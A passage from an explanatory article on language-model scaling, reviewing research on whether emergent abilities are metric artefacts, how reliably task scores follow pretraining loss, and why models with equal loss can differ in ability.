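The table also shows how much depends on the metric. As accuracy per step rises, the average number of wrong steps falls in a straight line, while the share of perfect answers stays low and then shoots up. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that this difference could explain many reported jumps. They assumed that the loss on each token of the answer follows a scaling law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant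 and α is negative. For an answer of k tokens, the two metrics are then approximately

exact match ≈ exp(−k × (N/c)^α)

edit distance ≈ k × [1 − exp(−(N/c)^α)]

Exact match is the probability that every token is right. Edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The researchers concede that tokens are not independent, but treating them as if they were reproduces the shape of the published curves.

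"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. With more test questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance even on exact match. The apparent zeros had come from small tests. A model that solves one question in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

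This is good evidence that there was progress along the flat part of the exact-match curve. It is less clear that the progress was in multiplication, because a model can often get the first and last digits of a product right without being able to carry, and edit distance gives partial credit for those digits.

Outsiders could query GPT-3 but few other model families, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo analysed published BIG-bench results for other models. They divided each model family's total improvement by the typical change from one model size to the next, so a high value means that most of the improvement came in a few large steps. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced possible jumps. In a separate list of jumps that a researcher had identified by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1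 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Both metrics are very common, however, so they would account for many of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference.

In a more direct test, the researchers took tasks on which the multiple-choice grade of Google's LaMDA models jumped and rescored the models' outputs with the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also warned that some jumps could be flukes, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations to search.

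In their last set of experiments, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. They chose vision models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt changes in such models' abilities. One experiment used networks that compress a photograph and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose suddenly. In another experiment, networks' accuracy at classifying single handwritten characters rose gradually, but a jump appeared when the researchers counted an answer as correct only if every character in a series was right.

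These experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any abrupt change in the model, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some of them appear to be mirages. Critics can also object that researchers usually pick the smooth metric after seeing the jump.

### Wrong options gain probability too

On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, two models might assign the following probabilities to a question's two options.

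| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Loss on the right option (nats) | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Right option's share of the two | 67% | 45% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Model's answer | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option five times the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that option is 1.61 nats lower. But the wrong option's probability rises even more, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Both probabilities can rise because the smaller model gave 97 per cent of its probability to text other than these two options. As a model learns what kind of answer a question needs, every plausible option becomes more likely.

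Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute at every stage between the log-probability of the right option and the final score.

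On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation between log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities made no difference, because the correlation was based on ranks and the conversion keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the probability of the right option by the total for all the options reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40 per cent. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong then weakened the relation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

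Most of the drop in correlation with compute on ARC Challenge therefore occurred before anyone applied a pass mark. This qualifies the earlier advice to use continuous metrics, because a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but it could not restore the correlation with compute, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

The right option has to be more probable than the most probable wrong option, whose probability also changes with scale. In Barak's comparison, this means the hurdle moves as well as the athlete. If a wrong option is more probable in smaller models on many questions, and the right one overtakes it at about the same model size on all of them, accuracy will jump even though every probability has changed gradually.

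Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that such fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close in probability to the right option. This is a good reason not to calculate accuracy from the average log-probability alone. Average accuracy can still be fairly steady, though, even if the results on individual questions are erratic. The researchers suggest that forecasters could extrapolate the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, but among cases where the right option had the same probability, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

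### Are the jumps only artefacts?

Jason Wei, the first author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* to the argument that the jumps come from the choice of metric. He accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but did not think this made the jumps unimportant, since people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be weak evidence of whether the model can add.

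This reply is compatible with most of the metric argument. Both sides can agree that the probability of a right answer rose steadily and that the model became useful suddenly. Wei also agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team could not predict the later rise in accuracy from the loss curves of small models alone.

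Wei's other objection is that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. His team's loss curve for a task that asks for text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, for example, has an elbow. He also plotted several BIG-bench metrics that give partial credit, and they rose sharply at the same scale as exact match. On some tasks, performance even gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply, and Wei doubted that any choice of metric would make such a curve predictable. A few such examples are enough to refute the claim that all jumps are artefacts, but they do not show how common the exceptions are.

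Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tested whether conjunction could explain the exceptions. They let a model answer the same question up to 100,000 times and counted how many attempts it needed to succeed. This can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000. They found that small models improved steadily with size even when they would score zero on an ordinary test.

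If the total loss on an answer is cN^(−α), the success rate P is exp(−cN^(−α)), and

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

so a plot of ln(−ln P) against ln N is a straight line that slopes downwards. Now suppose that a task has several steps and that each follows a law of this form with its own α. The line will be steep at first, while the quickly improving steps raise the success rate, and will then flatten as the slowest step becomes the limit. Conjunction can thus make a curve look abrupt on an ordinary graph, but on this one it predicts a slowdown.

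On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, Hu and colleagues found that the line instead became steeper as the models grew. They propose that a model may contain several circuits that can solve the same problem, and that a circuit which improves faster with scale eventually overtakes the others. The evidence for this is thin, because the tests had 20 questions per task, the largest model had 2.4 billion parameters, and the researchers call their check of the explanation superficial. But the steepening is hard to reconcile with the view that these jumps come from a chain of steadily improving steps.

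### Identical runs with different outcomes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds and found that some abilities appeared in only some runs.

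Researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

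Differences between training runs can make a scaling curve jump even when the average score rises steadily. Suppose, as a simplified example, that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score 5 per cent, and that the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average over many runs then rises evenly from 13.5 to 81.5 per cent. But a researcher who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 5 and 90 per cent, with a jump wherever the first success occurs. Zhao and colleagues found that, for the same task, some random seeds gave an abrupt curve and others gave a nearly straight one.

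The runs still fell into two clusters when the researchers measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous quantity, so the clusters are not an artefact of exact-match scoring. This is evidence against the view that a better metric will always reveal gradual progress in each model. The clusters also fit poorly with the idea that an ability appears at a fixed scale. No model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, succeeded on the longer additions. Above that minimum, some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most runs did.

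To test a larger language model without training it from scratch many times, Zhao and colleagues took one with about half a billion parameters and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, almost all copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, which is chance. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around chance or better. The split at 10 per cent therefore mostly reflected whether a copy had learned the format, rather than how much it knew about the academic subjects.

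The 80 copies also fell into groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). But their training loss formed one smooth peak, so nobody could have seen the MMLU groups from it.

The division was clearer in a grammar experiment, where small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Most six-layer models trained on a mixture that favoured the correct rule applied it to every new sentence of this kind, but some consistently applied the wrong one. Most three-layer models mixed the rules and scored about 70 per cent.

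These models are small, the tasks are deliberately simple, and retraining one layer is not the same as repeating a full pretraining run. Nobody knows how often large models divide in this way, because training even a few dozen at each size would cost far too much. Readers also can't tell from a published curve with one model per size whether a jump marks the scale that an ability requires or the first run that happened to acquire it.

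## How regularly does a task score follow pretraining loss?

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same pretraining loss as a large model trained on less. If loss tracks ability, the two should get similar scores on any given task. Du and colleagues, whose loss threshold came up earlier, tested this by training three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and saving a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They then tested every copy on 12 tasks, six in each language, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematics problems.

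### Models with the same loss

For each task, the points for all three model sizes fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted score against loss. When they plotted score against training compute instead, the sizes formed separate curves on most tasks. Loss was therefore a better guide to the score than training compute.

On eight of the 12 tasks, the score improved smoothly from the start and rose almost linearly as loss fell. The Pearson correlation between score and loss was between −0.96 and −0.99, where −1 means that all points lie exactly on a falling line. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the roughly 200 points come from only three training runs, and any two quantities that improve steadily during a run will correlate. The agreement between model sizes is better evidence. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on between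 33 and 500 billion tokens, and these separate runs largely followed the same curves.

Two families of models from other developers gave similar results. On each of six tasks, Pythia models of different sizes followed a single curve of score against loss. For Meta's LLaMA models, Du and colleagues read the losses and scores off published graphs. Most of those points fit this pattern too, but early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the graphs may be responsible. Each comparison was within one family, so the training text and the tokenizer stayed the same.

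### The threshold at 2.2

On the other four tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Two of these tasks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, consist of exam questions, and the other two are English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. All three models began to score above chance at about the same loss. Since larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, it is hard to attribute the change to something at a particular point in the training data, or to luck in a single run.

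Learning the multiple-choice format is not a sufficient explanation either, because scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension task with a format similar to MMLU's, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks are harder. This is plausible, but it does not explain why models become able to answer exam questions and do arithmetic at the same loss.

To find out whether the threshold came from the choice of metric, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two ways. The probability of the right option also began to improve only once the loss had passed the threshold. The Brier score, which is better when lower, did improve before the threshold, which looks like hidden progress. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose that each of four options is right equally often. A model that is always certain of the first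 option is wrong three quarters of the time, with a penalty of 2 for each mistake, so its average score is 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 25 per cent scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

on every question. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model takes any account of the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows some knowledge of the answers, and the models did not get below 0.75 until their loss had passed the threshold.

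Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the earlier finding that jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under the Brier score. They guess that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. On that assumption, they calculate that only the largest model did better on the four tasks shown than giving every option the same probability. If they are right, much of the smooth improvement came from smaller models learning to spread their probabilities more evenly.

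The threshold therefore still appears on the exam questions under two smoother metrics. Du and colleagues did not apply these metrics to the mathematics problems, where needing to get several steps right could by itself produce a long flat stretch.

A threshold in loss can also be converted into a threshold in model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

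L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If the threshold is η, a model passes it when

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, a slight error in η greatly changes the forecast model size. Suppose α is 0.1 and a forecaster estimates η − L∞ at 0.50 when it is really 0.45. The model then has to be (0.50/0.45)¹⁰, or almost three times, as large as forecast. The value of 2.2 is also specific to one corpus and one tokenizer, so developers who use others cannot simply adopt it.

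### Compression and average scores

To compare models from different developers, researchers need a common text and a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models using bits per character and described the loss as a measure of compression. An encoder can assign short codes to tokens to which a model gives high probability, so it needs fewer bits to store a text that the model predicts well. With an ideal encoder, the length of the compressed text is the model's total loss in bits.

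The researchers chose text to match three areas of ability: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning, with roughly 100 million characters of each. They used recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. Across 12 benchmarks in these areas, the average score had a correlation of −0.93 with average bits per character. The typical distance from the fitted line was 3.1 percentage points, not much more than rewording a prompt can cause. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95.

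Scores on single benchmarks also followed the line closely, which surprised the researchers. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA's trivia questions, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. Average accuracy on HellaSwag was above 80 per cent, which left little room for better models to score higher.

These results depended on how closely the text matched the task. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation to −0.93. When models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than either did alone. This supports Gwern's doubts about using one overall perplexity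 for every ability, but it also suggests that measuring loss on text that resembles the task would partly solve the problem.

The researchers left three models from Alibaba's Qwen series out of the mathematics fit. These models generally scored above the fitted line, and they gave unusually high probabilities to the text of two mathematics benchmarks, which suggests they had seen some of the questions in training. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the relation holds only for models that have not trained on the test. Compression can't show how much a developer has tuned a model for a particular benchmark.

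More importantly, Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models, in which the abilities had probably already appeared. A straight line could not hold over all levels of loss, because scores level off at chance and at 100 per cent. A strong correlation also does not show that a relation is linear. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, MMLU scores were flat and then rose, yet their correlation with loss was −0.90, about the same as the −0.89 that Huang and colleagues found on MMLU with web pages. The near-linear relation may therefore describe only models that have already passed the threshold.

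### Forty-six tasks

Both studies used a dozen tasks, most of them well known. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks and found much less regularity. They reanalysed results from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, for which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from one of three public text collections, C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb.

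For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted the score against validation loss and considered whether it followed a curve such as

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the formula holds, a plot of the score against exp(c × L) is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to better models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, fitted a line of this sort closely. The researchers divided the other 28 among five types.

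| Type | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example by falling and then rising |
| Noisy | It tends to improve, but the points are widely scattered |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises abruptly, along an S-shaped curve |

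The researchers give no numerical rule for how close a fit must be, or how much scatter makes a task noisy, so they sorted the tasks partly by judgement. If someone else moved five more of the 28 tasks into the predictable group, it would contain half of them.

The remaining tasks also differ in how irregularly their scores follow loss. Loss may determine the score on a breakthrough task almost completely, as it did for the exam questions of Du and colleagues, and a lower loss still tends to go with a better score on a noisy task. But someone who has seen only the weaker models' results could not predict stronger models' scores on a breakthrough task, and would have to allow for large errors on a noisy one.

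### The choice of validation text

The models in this reanalysis were trained on different corpora, so comparing them by loss requires a common validation text. The choice of that text can change which training corpus appears better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. The order reversed when they measured loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

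This is probably because RedPajama contains program code, while C4 consists of English web pages. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code much more than it improves its answers to questions about a passage. The invented figures below show how this can reverse the comparison.

| Model | Loss on C4 | Loss on code | CoQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, trained on C4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Smaller, trained on RedPajama | 3.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
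| Larger, trained on C4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 30% |

The two smaller models have the same loss on C4, and the one trained on RedPajama has the better task score. But its loss on code matches that of the larger model trained on C4, which scores higher. Comparing models with equal loss on code therefore makes C4 look like the better training corpus, although no model's answers have changed.

On HellaSwag, whether the models appeared to differ depended on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama followed the same curve of score against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the C4 models seemed far better, scoring higher even at a worse loss.

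These cases are a serious problem for anyone who ranks training corpora by how well models score at a given loss. They don't contradict Du and colleagues, who used a single training corpus. A developer who only wants to know which of two corpora leads to better answers can avoid the problem by comparing scores at equal compute.

### The same tasks in two studies

Details of the test can affect the relationship between loss and task score as much as the data does. Lourie and colleagues compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of DataDecide, a 2025 project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues that used ten of the same tasks. To put both sets of results on the same axis, they measured the loss on C4 of 200 saved copies of DataDecide models. Three of the ten tasks show how much the curves could differ.

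MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the DataDecide models followed a clean scaling curve, while the scores from Gadre and colleagues changed direction. Gadre and colleagues used a version with fewer answer options, so its chance level was higher. The prompts, the number of worked examples and the design of the models also varied, and it is unclear from this comparison which difference was responsible.

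The third task, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its scores seemed to show no trend in DataDecide, but they did show one in the results of Gadre and colleagues. In this case, the researchers could identify the cause of the difference, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal the trend.

The correlation between loss and task score can be much weaker when the models compared have similar losses. Suppose that a score rises by 10 points when loss falls by 1 nat, and that random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points. For models spread evenly over a range of 1 nat, the correlation is about −0.82. Over a range of 0.2 nats, it is only about −0.28, even though the relation between loss and ability is the same. A plot of a few dozen models in that narrower range might show no pattern.

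Lourie and colleagues left out a fourth shared task, a test of social reasoning called SIQA, because Gadre and colleagues had run at least some experiments with a version of the testing software that had wrong answers in its key. With a faulty key, a model that learned the right answers could appear to get worse.

### What the 39 per cent measures

The BoolQ result shows that a trendless curve may reflect the choice of models instead of the task. The same could be true of some of the 28 irregular tasks. Of the 104 models, 95 had at most 411 million parameters, and many tasks were too difficult for them. Gadre and colleagues found only 17 of the 46 tasks where at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 or more points above chance. If most models score near chance, their scores will look trendless or noisy, and a few successes among the largest models will look like a breakthrough.

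Small tests make this worse. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which could easily hide a slow improvement. The 39 per cent therefore applies to these tasks and mostly small models, and is not an estimate of how likely loss is to predict a new task for a much larger model. Huang and colleagues may have found more regularity because their models, nearly all with at least 6 billion parameters, could already do the tasks.

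Lourie and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion, calling the scaling of task scores unreliable under current practice. They compare the situation to the period when neural networks were notoriously hard to train, before researchers learned to make training routine. Better ways of measuring and fitting task scores might likewise make their scaling reliable. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the two projects they relied on may share biases they missed.

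Small models and poor measurement do not explain every irregularity. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on strings of symbols that represent molecules and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's chemical properties. Loss kept falling as training continued. But when the researchers froze the models and fitted a linear predictor to their internal representations, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the tasks. Larger models still tended to do better. All of these models fill in missing symbols instead of predicting the next token, and the researchers did not test them with prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary language models.

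Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss can also determine a task score without making it predictable. They trained models with up to 268 million parameters on one corpus and randomly varied the shape of the network. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, models with the same loss had similar scores, but the curve from loss to score differed greatly between tasks and sometimes changed direction. Some of the similarity in scores may be trivial, because models this small probably score close to chance on benchmarks as hard as MMLU.

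This distinction makes the results of Du and colleagues compatible with the 46-task study. A developer who keeps the data fixed can choose whichever of two designs reaches each level of loss with less compute, without knowing how task scores change with loss. Forecasters do need to know this relationship to predict a task score at the next level of loss.

### Why averages are more regular

Gadre and colleagues found that average error was much easier to predict than error on single tasks. They fitted an exponential curve to the average error rate on the 17 tasks where small models did well, and used it to predict the average for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The predictions for the three training corpora were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of the true error rate. Predictions for HellaSwag alone were off by between 26 and 82 per cent, and for ARC Easy by between 5 and 29 per cent.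 The accuracy of the best average prediction is probably partly luck, but even the worst is far more accurate than most of the single-task predictions.

An average over many tasks is more regular than a single task's score partly because random errors tend to cancel. If each of 17 task scores varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard deviation of 4/√17, or about 1 point. A task that gets worse with scale may also offset one that improves unusually quickly.

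Abrupt changes can add up to a smooth average too, as in the quantization model of loss. Suppose that each of ten tasks jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at a different loss, the first at 3.0, the next at 2.9 and so on down to 2.1. The average then rises by 10 points each time the loss falls by 0.1, roughly along a straight line. A forecaster could extend that line and correctly predict an average of 70 per cent at a loss of 2.4, but could not tell from the line alone which seven tasks the model could do.

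Averaging over more tasks gives a smoother curve only if the tasks' errors are largely independent and their scores jump at different levels of loss. The four hard tasks of Du and colleagues all began to improve at a loss of about 2.2, so their average score would also stay flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then begin to rise.

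## Can two models with the same loss differ in ability?

Suppose a validation corpus is half prose and half code. One model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on each half, and another has 1.8 on prose and 2.2 on code. Both have an average loss of 2.0, but the difference on code is large. If loss on code followed the scaling law for GPT-3, lowering it from 2.2 to 2.0 would take about seven times as much compute.

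Two models may differ even if their losses match on every kind of text. Cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

loss = entropy + KL divergence

A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor, plus the KL divergence, which is the average extra penalty for giving probabilities other than the true ones. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right, so all models that reach the lowest possible loss on some kind of text give the same probabilities to that text. But their internal computations can differ, and some may be more useful than others when a developer trains the model for a new task.

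### Training data

An early test of whether models with equal perplexity can differ in ability used HyperCLOVA, a Korean GPT-3-style model from the internet company Naver. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions on different sources of Korean text, with the same tokenizer and number of training steps. They measured perplexity on one validation corpus, with 10,000 examples from each of seven sources. They also tested the models on several tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt.

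| Training text | Perplexity | Film reviews (accuracy, %) | Reading comprehension (exact match, %) | News topics (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152.4 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Community forums | 170.9 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Comments | 225.4 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Modu (five public datasets) | 226.0 | 69.9 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| News | 234.8 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |

The film-review task is to classify a review as positive or negative. Always giving the most common answer scores 50.4 per cent on this task and an F1 of 8.3 on news topics. F1 is a score that penalises both missed headlines and wrong labels.

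The losses of the models trained on comments and on Modu differed by only 0.003 nats. Yet the comments model did 10 points better on film reviews, and the Modu model got twice as many reading questions right. The forum model had a loss 0.28 nats lower than the Modu model's but did much worse on all three tasks. Corpus size does not explain such gaps. When Shin and colleagues cut the blog and forum texts to 27 billion tokens each, the two models' losses were 0.025 nats apart, but the blog model scored 80 per cent on film reviews and the forum model scored 50 per cent.

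The models differed largely in how well they used the examples in the prompt. The news model scored 48.0 on news topics with no examples but only 14.4 with 70. The gaps between models also became much smaller when the researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on each task. Perplexity was a poor predictor of how well these models learned from a prompt, but the low-scoring models may still have had the relevant knowledge.

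Shin and colleagues also found that perplexity and task scores correlated well while a single model was training and the data stayed the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern across many models. They found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another text or on a task. Model size, tokenizer and optimiser settings generally had little effect on this relation. It also changed little between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

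A short derivation suggests why data might be special. Suppose that the losses on prose and code both follow power laws in compute, C:

L_prose − E_prose = A × C^(−a)

L_code − E_code = B × C^(−b)

E_prose and E_code are the losses that no amount of compute removes. Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives

L_code − E_code = B × [(L_prose − E_prose) / A]^(b/a)

The curve no longer depends on compute. An architecture that makes every unit of compute twice as effective on all text moves a model along the curve, exactly as doubling the compute would. Adding code to the training data lowers the loss on code more than the loss on prose, so it changes A and B and shifts the curve. A new architecture would also shift the curve if it helped more with some kinds of text than with others. The finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore means that most design changes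 help about equally with all kinds of text. This is an empirical pattern and may have exceptions.

### Optimisation and flat minima

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models that had the same loss and were trained on the same data. They used artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Some of it came from a random grammar and some from an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary. They trained models to fill in masked tokens until the loss was close to the minimum, then tested most of them with a linear probe, which fits a simple classifier to a model's internal representations without changing the model.

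On the grammar data, the minimum loss was 3.196 nats. A normally trained transformer with 235 million parameters reached 3.204, and a probe of its representations classified part of a sentence's grammatical structure with 49.2 per cent accuracy. The researchers trained a second transformer of the same size with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on such tasks without raising the loss. It reached a loss of 3.206, but the probe's accuracy was only 42.3 per cent, lower than for a normally trained model with 9 million parameters.

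They also considered an ideal look-up table that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities. It has the minimum loss by construction, yet a probe of it reached only 39.7 per cent. The normal transformer must therefore have learned something about the grammar that is hard to extract from the correct predictions alone.

Differences also appeared without any sabotage. When training continued after a model's loss had stopped falling, its accuracy on new tasks kept improving. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

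Liu and colleagues explain these differences by the flatness of the loss around the final weights. Let θ be the weights at a minimum and ε a small random change to them, with variance σ² in each weight. The average loss after the change is approximately

L(θ) + ½ × σ² × Tr(H)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. A flat minimum has a small Tr(H), so small changes to the weights do little damage. In a comparison on another grammar task, Tr(H) was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the sabotaged one, with accuracies of 55.7 and 50.2 per cent. The same random change would raise the sabotaged model's loss about 2.4 times as much.

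Ordinary training tends to find flat minima because text is never fully predictable. Each batch of examples contains some surprises, so the weights keep changing even after the average loss has stopped falling. Liu and colleagues prove that at a minimum of the loss, these changes are largest in the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Over time, they make the weights drift towards flatter places with the same loss. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent (a basic training algorithm), whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser.

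A toy language shows why a flatter solution might be more useful. Its sentences contain equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the network has to restore one missing bracket. It can count the brackets of each type, which takes two artificial neurons, or combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions have the same loss on this task, but only counting can easily be reused to find how unbalanced an arbitrary string is. Liu and colleagues prove that, for this language, the flattest solution transfers to the new task with high probability.

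Outside the toy language, the evidence linking flatness to ability is mostly correlational. Tr(H) also depends on the scale of the weights. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but alters Tr(H), so comparisons between differently built models can mislead. No large language model is known to be near the minimum loss on real text. Two such models with the same loss usually make different predictions, so it would be hard to tell how much of a difference in score came from flatness.

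### Sparse models

Architecture is a clearer reason why two models with the same loss can differ in ability. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If each of these layers has 64 experts and uses two per token, the model has far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Adding experts usually lowers the loss and adds little compute per token.

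In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. The models kept getting better at tasks that depend on memorised knowledge, but their reasoning performance levelled off. They also proved that some graph problems can't be solved with any number of experts of a given width, though a slightly wider ordinary (dense) model can solve them. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning scores could stall or fall while the pretraining loss kept improving. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token tended to reason better.

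This fits the difference between storing facts and carrying out a calculation. More parameters give a model more room to store facts, even if it uses only a few of those parameters at a time. A calculation with several dependent steps needs enough computation on the current tokens, and inactive experts don't add any.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of tokens depend on a memorised fact, 1 per cent depend on a calculation, and a baseline model has a loss of 4.0 nats on both kinds. Its average loss could then fall by the same amount in two ways.

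| Change to the model | Loss on facts | Loss on calculations | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experts | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| More compute per token | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

The two models have the same average loss, but in calculations, the one with more compute per token gives the right token e (about 2.7) times the probability that the other model does. Calculations are rare, so the other model's slightly larger gain on facts is enough to offset this in the average.

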